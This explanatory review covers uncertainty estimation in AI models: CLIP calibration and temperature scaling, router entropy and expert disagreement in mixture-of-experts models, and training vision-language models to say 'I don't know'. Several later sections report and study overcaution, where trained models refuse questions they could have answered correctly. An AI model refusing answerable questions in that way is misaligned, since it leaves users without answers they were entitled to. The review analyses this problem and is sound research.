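CLIP shows how much depends on the steps after the representation. To classify a picture, it turns each class name into a vector and compares it with the picture's vector. Each class gets a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(score_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score_j ÷ T)

The sum runs over all classes. T is the temperature, and a higher T spreads the probabilities more evenly. With scores of 5, 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 94.6% when T is 1 and 76.6% when T is 2. The picture's representation and the answer are the same in both cases.

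Early work, mostly on models trained on WIT, the original CLIP dataset, reported that CLIP was well calibrated. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP models without task-specific training and found that calibration depends on the training data. It varied much more among models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web pictures, than among those trained on WIT. Models trained on a LAION subset of 80 million image-caption pairs were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

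Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet generally raised both accuracy and calibration error. Choosing better training data improved classification but not calibration. Rewording the class descriptions, which doesn't change the image's vector, could also raise accuracy without improving calibration.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more extreme example from test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to unlabelled pictures while it is in use. One such method, TPS, shifts the vectors that represent the classes. On average over four difficult variants of ImageNet, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 57.19% to 63.23%, but it also raised the ECE from 4.97 to 28.47 percentage points.

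Most of this damage did not require any change in the answers. On one of the four variants, TPS left CLIP's answer unchanged for 65.9% of the pictures. Accuracy on those pictures therefore stayed the same, but average confidence rose by 29.7 points and ECE by 20.3. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with other adaptation methods, though some raised confidence much less.

### What temperature scaling can repair

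Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence by adjusting a single number, T, without retraining the model. An operator chooses the T that minimises the average of −ln p(correct class) on labelled pictures that the model did not train on. If the model is overconfident, the best T is above its original value.

Temperature scaling worked well on the CLIP models in Tu and colleagues' study. They fitted the temperature T on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested it on the other half and on several altered versions of ImageNet. When they applied this correction to every model, CLIP without fine-tuning was better calibrated than the other groups, even on the altered versions. Much of its original calibration error must therefore have come from the scale of its scores. Temperature scaling also changed the ranking in Ericsson and colleagues' study, where two self-supervised models overtook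 the supervised one after fine-tuning.

A fitted temperature is less reliable if the model or the images change afterwards. With a temperature fitted on other data, the average ECE of CLIP with TPS fell from 28.47 to 14.14 points, still almost three times that of the original CLIP. For another adaptation method, TDA, the same procedure raised the ECE on one image dataset from 1.50 to 10.95 points.

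Jiang and colleagues propose choosing a temperature for each picture, without labels. Their method compares the entropy of the class probabilities before and after adaptation. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, the method raises the temperature until the original entropy is restored. Otherwise it changes nothing. This reduced the average ECE with TPS to 8.19.

However, the method relies on the original CLIP's uncertainty being about right. On Caltech101, a set of photos of everyday objects and animals, the original CLIP was underconfident. DPE, an adaptation method, corrected this and cut the ECE from 5.07 to 1.69, but restoring the original entropy raised the ECE to 5.38.

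Changing the temperature does not change the order of the classes for a picture, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. With more than two classes, it can change which of two pictures gets the higher confidence, which may shift the AUROC slightly. But it cannot add information that the scores lack. If Anna's happy and angry faces have the same vector, they get the same scores and therefore the same confidence at every temperature.

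A VLM has more steps between the picture and its stated confidence. The vision encoder, the language model and later preference training can each introduce an error.

Temperature scaling adjusts token probabilities. When a VLM writes "90%" after its answer, a new temperature only changes how likely the model is to write that number. An operator could instead use checked answers to replace each stated confidence with the measured accuracy of answers given with that confidence. This would not have helped much with the small model that Ferdous tested, because its stated confidence barely changed even when its accuracy fell sharply.

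## Does hesitation in the router, or disagreement among experts, reveal uncertainty?

Disagreement among experts can reveal uncertainty, but the clearest evidence comes from experts trained as separate networks. Hesitation in the router has mostly been a weak signal, and in one language model more hesitation went with less uncertainty. The main experiments test whether these signals detect errors or unfamiliar inputs, or whether they save computation, but not whether a model can use them to abstain.

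### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, with many smaller blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets the model store more without a proportional increase in computation. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) tests a version of Gemma 4 that has about 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. Each of its MoE layers uses eight of 128 experts for each token, plus one further expert that processes every token.

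Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, divides the choice of experts into three stages. A small network called the router compares the token's hidden state with a learned vector for each expert, which gives every expert a score. A softmax, the same formula that turns CLIP's scores into class probabilities, then turns these scores into probabilities. Finally, the layer keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities, rescales those probabilities so that they sum to one, and uses them as weights:

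output = Σ w_i × E_i(h)

where h is the token's hidden state, E_i(h) is the output of expert i, w_i is its rescaled weight, and the sum runs over the selected experts.

Router entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its probability before the selection:

H = −Σ g_i × ln g_i

where g_i is the probability of expert i and the sum runs over all the experts. It is zero if one expert gets all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of experts, if they all get the same.

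Expert disagreement has several definitions. The simplest takes each number in the experts' outputs, computes its variance across the experts, and averages the variances:

D = (1 ÷ d) × Σ Var(e_1j, …, e_Mj)

where e_ij is the j-th number in the output of expert i, M is the number of experts compared, d is the length of an output, and the sum runs over j.

Router entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates the routing probabilities. Measuring disagreement among all the experts takes more, because the model must also run the experts it would normally skip.

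### A sure router and four different outputs

Suppose a layer has four experts, each expert outputs two numbers, and the layer selects two experts per token. The table shows two invented tokens.

| Token | Router probabilities | Router entropy | Expert outputs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 0.29 | (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) | 2 |
| B | 25% each | 1.39 | (1, 1) from all four | 0 |

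For token A, the router assigns almost all the probability to one expert, but the experts' outputs point in four different directions. For token B, the router assigns equal probability to every expert, but the choice makes no difference because they all give the same output. A warning based on router entropy would flag only token B, while one based on disagreement among experts would do the opposite.

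Token A does not obviously deserve a warning, because the layer selects the first two experts and, after rescaling, the first has a weight of about 97%. The third and fourth never run in normal use, so their outputs cannot affect the answer.

Weighting the disagreement by the router's probabilities might seem to solve this, but it can mix up the two signals. Fonseca and colleagues measure the similarity of the selected experts as

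S = Σ g_i × g_j × cos(e_i, e_j)

over all pairs of selected experts, including each expert paired with itself. The cosine is 1 for outputs that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Token A's two selected experts are exact opposites, yet S is (0.94 − 0.03)², or 0.83. Token B's are identical, and S is only (0.25 + 0.25)², or 0.25. The formula uses the probabilities before rescaling, so a low value may only mean that the router spread its probability widely. With rescaled weights the order would be right, at 0.88 for token A and 1 for token B.

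### Splitting an image generator into four paths

*EMoE* measures disagreement among experts in text-to-image diffusion. Its main model combines four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion published online, including one for photographs and one for anime. In normal use, the model combines the outputs of two experts at each MoE layer. To measure uncertainty, the researchers split the computation at the first MoE layer into four paths, one for each expert, and the later layers work as usual within each path. During the first of 25 denoising steps, they record 81,920 numbers from the middle of the network on each path. The uncertainty score is the variance of each number across the four paths, averaged over all the numbers.

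All four paths start from the same random noise, so any variance comes from the experts. This avoids the problem that makes variety among finished pictures a poor sign of ignorance.

The researchers translated 10,000 English captions into Finnish, a language they expected the generator to know much less well. Pictures generated from the Finnish prompts did match the original English captions less closely, averaging 16.4 on a CLIP-based score, compared with 31.4 for the English prompts. Expert disagreement separated the Finnish prompts from the English ones with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.543 for router entropy and 0.571 for DECU, an earlier method for diffusion models.

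Simple software could identify Finnish far more reliably than that, so the result is interesting only if disagreement tracks what the generator has learned. Some evidence suggests it does. Finnish prompts containing the word "pizza", which is the same in both languages, often led to better pictures than other Finnish prompts, and 46.7% of them fell in the quarter with the lowest uncertainty. Across 25 languages, average disagreement and average picture quality correlated at −0.79. However, this correlation compares whole languages and does not show that the score can pick out which prompts will fail within a single language.

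Among English prompts, the uncertainty estimate in *EMoE* barely predicts how well a picture will match its caption. *EMoE* sorted 40,000 English prompts by uncertainty and divided them into quarters. The average match score fell steadily, but only from 31.58 in the most certain quarter to 31.22 in the least certain. Declining the least certain quarter would raise the average from 31.44 to 31.51, which no user would notice. *EMoE* calls some of the differences between quarters large, but it measures them against a spread of about 0.16 points, which seems much too small to be the spread of scores for individual pictures.

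The comparison with router entropy is also limited because this router was never trained. It weights the experts by comparing the prompt with written descriptions of what each one does well and badly, such as "cinematic, portrait, photograph". The 0.543 is therefore weak evidence about routers that learn together with their experts. A second model in the study combines four successive releases of Stable Diffusion and gives them all the same description, so its router must assign 25% to each for every prompt. Router entropy therefore cannot vary, yet disagreement among the experts still tracked picture quality.

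### Rival predictions or parts of a sum?

*EMoE*'s experts are closer to an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, than to the experts in a typical MoE model. The members of an ensemble tend to agree when the training data determine the answer, but may give different answers when the relevant data are missing. Their disagreement is therefore a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

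Experts trained together in one model are different, because training rewards them for a useful weighted sum, so one expert's output need not be a complete prediction. Their outputs can differ without being competing estimates of the same answer, just as 3 and 4 differ but add up to 7. Splitting such a model into one path per expert would also run it in a way it was never trained to run, and the paths might diverge for that reason alone.

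*EMoE* suggests using its score to abstain or filter prompts before the generator finishes a picture, but does not test this. The score is quick to compute, though. Generating one picture took 4.5 seconds with the score and 3.6 seconds without it.

### Looking for false answers in text

Fonseca and colleagues tested two models whose experts did train together: Gemma 4 and the smaller OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and also selects eight. Gemma 4 accepts images, but they gave it only text. Each model answered questions with and without a passage of evidence, and another language model, GLM-5.1, labelled the false or unsupported parts of the answers. The researchers then trained a detector, InnerExpert, to predict these labels from the answering model's internal signals.

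The table gives the AUROC for detecting answers with false or unsupported content, averaged over five question sets. HaluNet is an existing detector that uses token probabilities, output entropy and hidden states, but no expert signals.

| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Spread of expert use over the answer | 0.613 | 0.884 |
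| Hidden-state score (no expert signals) | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert (all signals) | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Router entropy was only slightly better than guessing on OLMoE. On Gemma 4, it tended to be higher for the good answers. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 0.673, but an operator would need labelled answers from each model to know whether to reverse it. The relationship between expert similarity and answer quality also reversed between the two models.

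The spread of expert use looks much better on Gemma 4, at 0.884, but it may partly measure answer length. It counts which experts the model has used since the start of the answer, and a longer answer has more chances to use different ones. In the published examples, Gemma 4 often replies in a few words, such as "Queen Mary 2", when it has the evidence, and in full sentences when it does not.

The presence of an evidence passage strongly predicts the label. In the detectors' training data, 85.4% of Gemma 4's answers without evidence contained false or unsupported content, compared with 13.3% of those with evidence. A detector given only whether the passage was present would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on these answers. The test sets also mix the two conditions, so part of every high score in the table may come from detecting the passage rather than uncertainty about the answer.

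HaluNet could exploit the same clue, so comparing it with InnerExpert is fairer than relying on the absolute scores. But InnerExpert's lead is only 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma 4, and the two detectors differ in their other inputs and in the classifier that combines them. The choice of classifier alone can change the score by more than that lead. When Fonseca and colleagues replaced InnerExpert's best classifier with a random forest, another standard method, its score on OLMoE fell from 0.882 to 0.733. Training the same classifier with and without the expert signals would show what those signals add.

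The test also measured only detection, since the models never withheld an answer. In normal use, a detector might still be useful for long answers, because InnerExpert scores each token and could mark the doubtful part. Its token-level AUROC was about 0.74 on OLMoE and 0.75 on Gemma 4. Collecting all the signals and running the detector made generation take about three times as long.

### Routers that output a range of scores

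An ordinary router gives each expert a single score, and a tiny change in the input can alter which experts score highest. Li added slight noise to the router's input in Granite, a 3-billion-parameter model, and compared the experts selected with and without the noise. Their overlap averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same experts and 0 means none in common.

Li's remedy is a Bayesian router, which represents each score as a range of plausible values. In the most successful version, a small extra network predicts each expert's average score, how much it varies, and which scores tend to rise and fall together. The router draws several sets of scores from these ranges, averages the resulting probabilities and selects the top experts. The overlap under noise rose to 0.90. The sum of the predicted variances across experts also provides a new uncertainty signal.

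*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) applied the method to three language models that answered multiple-choice questions. On elementary science questions, Granite's calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.252 to 0.015, while accuracy changed only from 74.6% to 74.0%. The error also fell from 0.127 to 0.014 for a Qwen model and from 0.168 to 0.054 for a DeepSeek model. These are large improvements, but the main comparisons leave out ordinary temperature scaling of the answer probabilities, a simple correction that might have removed much of the error without changing the router.

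Li fine-tuned Granite on the elementary science questions and tested which signals, including the router's own, could distinguish them from medical exam questions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Ordinary router | Bayesian router |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's final output | 0.762 | 0.853 |
| Router entropy | 0.679 | 0.692 |
| Variance of the router's scores | Not available | 0.844 |

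With the ordinary router, the entropy of the final output was a better signal than router entropy. The variance of the Bayesian router's scores was much better than either, but the final output of the same model was slightly better still. Li and Wicker conclude that the router's variance is a better signal than the entropy of the prediction, but their main table compares it only with router entropy, and the thesis figures do not support their conclusion. A Bayesian router seems to improve the signal from the final output so much that there is little reason to read the router separately.

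Score variance lost its advantage over router entropy when the change of subject was smaller, from one set of elementary science questions to another. Li and Wicker report an AUROC of 0.609 for score variance and 0.615 for router entropy on the easier of their two sets.

Another of their designs predicts a temperature for each token and uses it to flatten or sharpen the router's probabilities. On the medical questions, the resulting router entropy has an AUROC of 0.683 in Li's thesis and 0.834 in the later paper, although both used the same base model and datasets. We can't rely on either figure until someone explains the difference. The predicted temperature scored 0.512, about the same as guessing, which Li attributes to training that drove it towards low values for all inputs.

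Neither study tests abstention. Recognising that a question is medical is also different from recognising that an answer is wrong, since the model may answer some medical questions correctly.

### Specialists can differ without doubt

Experts may disagree because only one of them is suited to the input. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, studied a system that labels every pixel of a traffic scene as road, tree, car and so on. One expert had learned from city streets and the other from highways. A gate, which plays the role of a router, then learned how much weight to give each. They measure disagreement about a pixel's class as

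V = average of (p_e − p)²

where p_e is the probability that expert e gives to the class, and p is the probability from the whole system.

Suppose the picture shows a pedestrian crossing in a city. For one pixel, the city expert gives the correct class a probability of 95% and the highway expert gives it 20%. The gate relies entirely on the city expert, so the system's probability is also 95%. V is (0² + 0.75²) ÷ 2, or about 0.28, which is a lot of disagreement about a pixel that the system labels correctly and with good reason.

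Expert variance was nevertheless the best of the MoE measures at marking the regions that the system got wrong when Pavlitska and colleagues corrupted the pictures with noise, blur and other faults. It was poorly calibrated, which is partly to be expected because a variance is not a probability of error. The gate's entropy hardly differed between familiar scenes and ambiguous ones unlike those in training, so it gave almost no indication that the input had changed.

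Pavlitska and colleagues also trained up to ten experts on the same city pictures, so none had its own speciality. These experts were complete networks trained separately, like those in *EMoE*. Adding experts did not consistently improve calibration, and ordinary ensembles were slightly better overall. They tested whether uncertainty indicates mistakes, which is useful for deciding when to abstain, but the system still labels every pixel.

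Conversely, *EMoE* acknowledges that disagreement between experts is uninformative if they behave almost identically, because they will also agree on their mistakes.

### Router entropy as a guide to computation

*GeMoE* (Cai, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses router entropy in vision-language models, but its purpose is to save computation. An ordinary MoE layer runs the same number of experts for every token, whereas GeMoE runs between one and eight, using more for tokens with higher router entropy.

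If the router gives one expert 99% of the weight and another 1%, running the second can barely change the output. If it gives each of them 50%, leaving one out could lose half of the useful contribution. Training therefore penalises the model whenever a token with higher entropy does not receive sufficiently more experts than one with lower entropy. Cai and colleagues report that the models kept 99.5% of their original performance on average, while expert use became 36.5% sparser.

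They also ran an experiment more closely related to uncertainty. They sorted 4,000 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset by average router entropy in the multimodal MoE model MolmoE-1B-7B. Increasing the number of experts from two to eight clearly improved accuracy on high-entropy questions, but it helped little on low-entropy questions and sometimes reduced accuracy.

Router entropy therefore gives some information about when more computation will help, but that does not make it a sign that an answer is wrong. A model may need eight experts to answer one question correctly, yet need only one for a question about an unfamiliar beetle and still give the wrong name. GeMoE uses more of the model when entropy is high, and its reported results concern efficiency, not abstention.

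### What shapes a router's probabilities

Router entropy depends partly on how developers keep all the experts in use. Without some correction, a router can send most tokens to a few favourites, and the others then learn very little. Li describes the most common remedy, a load-balancing loss added to the main training objective:

loss = N × Σ f_i × P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it over a batch of tokens.

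Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If every token goes to the same expert with certainty, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of 25%, the loss is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1.

This loss does not force the router to spread its probability across experts for each token. It equals 1 whether the router gives every expert 25% for every token or gives a single expert 100% each time, provided the choices balance out over the batch. But it can stop the router from using an expert as often as the task alone would favour, which may spread the router's probability for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

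Another common penalty, the router z-loss, directly discourages large scores for each token. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the first expert a probability of 95%. Halving the 4 to 2 lowers this to 71%, although the order of the experts stays the same. Two models could store the same knowledge and still have very different router entropies because their developers chose different penalties. An entropy threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

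A more basic objection is that a router chooses which experts to use without checking whether their output will be true. A sharp photograph of a rare beetle may closely resemble insect pictures in the training data. The router could then send the photograph's tokens to the usual experts with near certainty, even if none of them helps name the species. It could also hesitate between two experts that are equally good at reading a street sign. Router entropy would then be low for the wrong species name and high for the correct reading of the sign. Fonseca and colleagues found a relationship in this direction on Gemma 4.

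Expert signals also cannot contain information missing from the hidden state that enters the layer, because the router and the experts compute their outputs from it using fixed weights. If the vision encoder has lost the small print in a photograph, comparing experts will not recover it. Expert signals might still make existing information easier to read, just as a simple formula can reveal a pattern that a linear probe would miss.

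### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful experiment would test whether a jointly trained multimodal MoE model abstains better when expert signals are added to a good ordinary detector. Gemma 4 would be a convenient choice because its weights are open, it accepts images, and Fonseca and colleagues have already extracted its expert signals for text.

The questions would need to cover missing evidence and missing facts separately. For missing evidence, researchers could pair photographs that differ only in whether the relevant detail is visible. For missing facts, they could use clear photographs and label each fact as known or unknown to that model by sampling repeated answers, as Song and colleagues did. Answer length and the amount of accompanying text should be similar across the groups, so that a detector cannot use them to tell the groups apart.

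The researchers would then train the same classifier twice, once with token probabilities and hidden states, and once with router entropy and expert disagreement added. They would choose the layers and settings on one set of questions and test both versions on different subjects and benchmarks. Specialised experts may routinely disagree, so to avoid false warnings the researchers could compare each pair's disagreement with its usual level on familiar questions.

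Finally, both versions would decide which answers to withhold, using thresholds that give the same rate of false abstention, say 5%. The expert signals would be worth collecting if the version that uses them caught clearly more of the questions the model should decline. If it caught no more, an operator could ignore the signals and save computation. The results might differ between the two kinds of question. For example, disagreement among experts might rise when part of a photograph is missing but stay low when the model confidently gives a beetle the wrong name.

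## Can examples teach a model to refuse without refusing too much?

Examples can teach a model to refuse, but in most experiments the model also starts refusing questions it could have answered. How often this happens depends heavily on the training method. Models trained to imitate refusals lose many correct answers, while those trained on pairs of better and worse replies usually lose fewer. Some of the learned caution carries over to unfamiliar subjects, though a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on several published tests.

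### Examples have to fit the model

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate replies, whether or not they match what it has already learned. Suppose the training data pair a sharp photograph of a rare beetle with "I don't know". That reply is right for a model that never learned the species name, but it trains a model that did learn the name to withhold it. If the data give the name instead, a model that hasn't already learned it can be trained to guess. Models need to see a fact many times to learn it reliably, so one or two examples mostly teach the model to give a specific name whether or not it has learned the right one.

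Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured this second effect in a text model, Qwen3-4B. They split training answers into claims and checked which claims the model could already recall. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of known claims in the answers. The version trained only on known claims refused 214 of 500 requests for a biography, and 51.8% of the claims in its other replies were correct. When half the training claims were known, the model refused 13 requests, and 39.5% of the claims in its other replies were correct. When none were known, it refused four.

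All three versions saw the same number of refusals, so much of the difference must have come from the answers. The answers also varied in length, which may explain part of it. The most cautious version gave fewer correct claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the half-and-half version.

"I don't know" labels can also go out of date during training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* trained a text model only on questions it already answered well, and the model's accuracy rose on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong before. If some of those questions keep a fixed "I don't know" label, the model learns to refuse them just as it becomes able to answer them. *SAVOR* (2026) avoids fixed labels by treating a question as uncertain when most of the model's current attempts are wrong.

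Missing evidence needs no such tailoring, because no model can read a number plate that the photograph doesn't show.

### From ten answers to a preference

Song and colleagues built their Visual-Idk dataset (April 2026) around missing knowledge. They started with InfoSeek, whose questions combine a picture with encyclopaedic facts. A stronger VLM removed questions that had unclear pictures or imprecise answers, or that required only reading or simple perception. The target model, LLaVA-1.5, then answered each remaining question ten times, and the researchers counted a question as known if at least seven answers were correct. The resulting dataset has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% of them known.

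Each question has a preferred reply and a rejected one. For a known question, the preferred reply is the correct answer and the rejected one is "I don't know". For an unknown question, the preferred reply is "I don't know" and the rejected one is the model's most confident wrong answer.

The model first learns to imitate the preferred replies. It then trains on the pairs, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

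loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_w ÷ r_w) − ln(p_l ÷ r_l)])

p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and r_w and r_l are the same probabilities before this stage of training. β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the ratios p_w/r_w and p_l/r_l are both 1, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the model initially gives the preferred reply, "I don't know", a probability of 20% and the rejected reply, a wrong species name, a probability of 40%. If training swaps these probabilities and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

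Song and colleagues also tried CPO and ORPO, two related methods that do not need the earlier probabilities. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, as percentages of all test questions. The hint is a prompt that allows "I don't know" and shows two example replies.

| Training | Correct answers, no hint | Right refusals, no hint | Correct answers, with hint | Right refusals, with hint |
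|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 45.5% | 12.4% |
| Imitation only | 34.4% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 42.8% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 40.0% | 26.5% |

The main measure, the truthful rate, adds correct answers to right refusals. The headline improvement is from 57.9% for the untrained model to 67.3% for the CPO version, both with the hint. Right refusals rose by 12.1 points and correct answers fell by 2.7.

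Imitation caused a much larger loss of correct answers. With the hint, the model refused 92% of the unknown questions, but it correctly answered at most 46% of the known ones. The published figures don't separate refusals from mistakes on the remaining known questions, although Song and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive refusal.

Song and colleagues say that ORPO had the highest truthful rate without the hint, at 60.0%, but imitation's rate was higher, at 67.1%. ORPO gave 11.5 points more correct answers than imitation but 18.6 points fewer correct refusals, so it is preferable only if the additional answers matter more than the lost refusals.

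### A hundred questions, before and after

An invented example shows what the truthful rate can hide. A model faces 100 questions, of which it knows 60.

| Version | Correct answers | Errors | Right refusals | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| After imitating refusals | 36 | 6 | 36 | 22 |
| After preference training | 50 | 22 | 22 | 6 |

Preference training and imitation both raise the truthful rate from 56% to 72%, but preference training leaves 14 more correct answers, and imitation leaves 16 fewer errors.

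A single count of "truthful" replies isn't enough to choose between the three versions, because the best choice depends on how much an error matters. With one point for a correct answer and zero for a refusal, the versions score 10, 30 and 28 if an error loses one point. If an error loses four points, as it might for someone reading a drug label, they score −122, 12 and −38, and the model that refuses too much is the best choice. If an error loses only a quarter of a point, they score 43, 34.5 and 44.5, and imitation has made the model worse than it was.

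### Questions a model gets right some of the time

*Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced InBoL, an earlier method that uses the one-point version of this score. The paper defines two boundaries beyond which a model should refuse. A question crosses the extrinsic boundary if the picture lacks the necessary information, and the intrinsic boundary if the picture contains the information but the model cannot perceive it or lacks the knowledge to use it.

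For the intrinsic boundary, they estimated confidence from the share of sampled answers that were correct. Using thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, they labelled high-confidence questions as known, low-confidence questions as unknown, and the rest as mixed. For the extrinsic boundary, they paired questions with the wrong pictures and had GPT-4o write questions that could not be answered from the pictures.

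The mixed group matters because a yes-or-no label fits it badly. If a model names a bird correctly six times out of ten, Visual-Idk labels the question unknown and trains the model to refuse. Under the one-point score, answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, which is better than silence. InBoL's imitation training leaves such questions out. Its preference training, confidence-aware DPO, uses two pairs:

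loss = −[c × f(correct over wrong) + (1 − c) × f(refusal over wrong)]

where c is the model's confidence and f is the logarithm in the DPO formula. For the bird, a correct answer gets 60% of the weight and a refusal 40%, and both are preferred to a wrong name.

The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B did on two test sets from outside the training data: A-OKVQA, which needs everyday knowledge, and MMMU, which has university-level questions.

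| Test set | Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | None | 78.6% | 0% | 21.4% |
| A-OKVQA | Imitation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 8.3% |
| A-OKVQA | Confidence-aware DPO | 72.2% | 17.6% | 10.1% |
| MMMU | None | 34.7% | 0% | 65.3% |
| MMMU | Imitation | 15.2% | 69.7% | 15.1% |
| MMMU | Confidence-aware DPO | 19.7% | 56.7% | 23.7% |

On A-OKVQA, imitation reduced correct answers by 23.1 points and errors by 13.2 points. Confidence-aware DPO had a much better tradeoff, reducing correct answers by 6.3 points and errors by 11.3.

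The MMMU result is less impressive. The score rose from −30.6 to 0.1 with imitation and to −4.0 with DPO, but a program that refused every question would score 0. The refusals were still selective, since accuracy on the questions the models answered rose from 34.7% to 50.2% with imitation and to 45.4% with DPO.

Over-refusal appears in other settings too. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) reports that training video models to decline made them refuse questions they had previously answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested text models that can look up information in documents. Fine-tuning raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Many of these refusals were unnecessary, because the model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions it declined before it was fine-tuned.

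Training a model to refuse can also make its remaining answers less accurate. On a test of visual illusions and misleading images, one recipe in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) raised abstention by 3.9 points but lowered accuracy among the remaining yes-or-no answers by 5.9 points. Selective refusal should have raised that accuracy.

### When every question calls for a refusal

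Zhu and colleagues trained models on MoHoBench, whose questions are all unanswerable. The honest replies came from GPT-4o and o1, and the dishonest ones came from the models being trained. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of general preference data to discourage the models from refusing every question.

Imitation raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.9% to 98.9%, while its MMMU accuracy fell only from 50.9% to 49.8%. But the quality of its explanations dropped from 7.0 to 3.1 out of ten, where scores up to 3 mean that a refusal gives no explanation. Without an explanation, a user doesn't learn whether to take another photograph or ask a different question. DPO reached a lower refusal rate, 83.0%, but kept most of the explanation quality, at 6.2.

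In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) examined such refusals more closely, using 900 MoHoBench questions about pictures absent from training. Imitation training raised the refusal rates of three VLMs to between 88% and 95% without any hint. However, 15% to 31% of these models' responses, depending on the model and prompt, mixed refusal with an attempt to answer. A reply such as "The picture doesn't show this, but they are probably locals" would count as mixed. With ORPO, the share of mixed responses reached 33% on one model. DPO raised Qwen's refusal rate from 34.7% to 88.7%, but InternVL3-8B's only from 26.6% to 31.1%.

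None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in a picture. This shows that the models don't refuse everything, but little else, because these requests look nothing like MoHoBench questions. A model that had learned to decline anything that sounds speculative would also pass. A better test would ask answerable questions in the style of MoHoBench about the same pictures.

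### Stating doubt without withholding the answer

Another approach keeps the answer and adds a statement of confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes an early text version, R-Tuning, which trains a model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether it originally answered correctly.

*MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) does this for every sentence of a VLM's reasoning. If a model mistakes a drum for a shield in its first sentence, the rest may follow logically and end in a confident wrong answer. A warning after the first sentence would show where the problem began.

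In a warm-up at the start of training, the researchers give each sentence an internal confidence score, using three measures based on token probabilities and one of how well the sentence matches the picture. They divide the scores into five levels, add a phrase to each sentence that expresses its level, such as "I'm uncertain about this", and fine-tune the model on the result.

The phrases then serve as numbers in a reinforcement learning stage. The model writes its own reasoning, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts it towards higher reward. One part of the reward is the share of sentences that agree with reference reasoning written by GPT-4o. The other two parts are averages over the sentences:

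calibration reward = 1 − 2 × (correctness − stated confidence)²

self-consistency reward = 1 − 2 × (internal confidence − stated confidence)²

Correctness is 1 for a right sentence and 0 for a wrong one, so a stated confidence of 75% gives a calibration reward of 0.875 if the sentence is right and −0.125 if it is wrong.

These two rewards conflict when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose its internal confidence is 90% for a kind of sentence that is always false. The calibration reward is highest when the model states a confidence of zero, and the self-consistency reward is highest when it states 90%. With equal weights, their sum is highest at 45%, so the model's stated confidence would still be too high.

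The reinforcement stage nevertheless helped. On A-OKVQA, the average gap between confidence and correctness for individual sentences fell from 0.427 after the warm-up to 0.304, and answer accuracy rose from 76.8% to 83.5%. On CulturalVQA, which was not in the training data, the gap fell from 0.456 to 0.361 and accuracy rose from 41.9% to 44.8%. The remaining gaps are still large, and the experiments don't test whether a threshold on the stated confidence would withhold the answers it should. However, the user still sees the answer and can judge the warning.

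### Its own limits, or the look of a hard question?

A model can do well on familiar data by learning which topics usually come with a refusal, without recognising the few answers it knows.

The best transfer test for Visual-Idk used ScienceQA questions, half of which the model knew the answers to. After ORPO training on Visual-Idk alone, correct refusals rose from 25.8% to 35.7% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 30.3% to 28.1%. This is a modest gain on a different subject.

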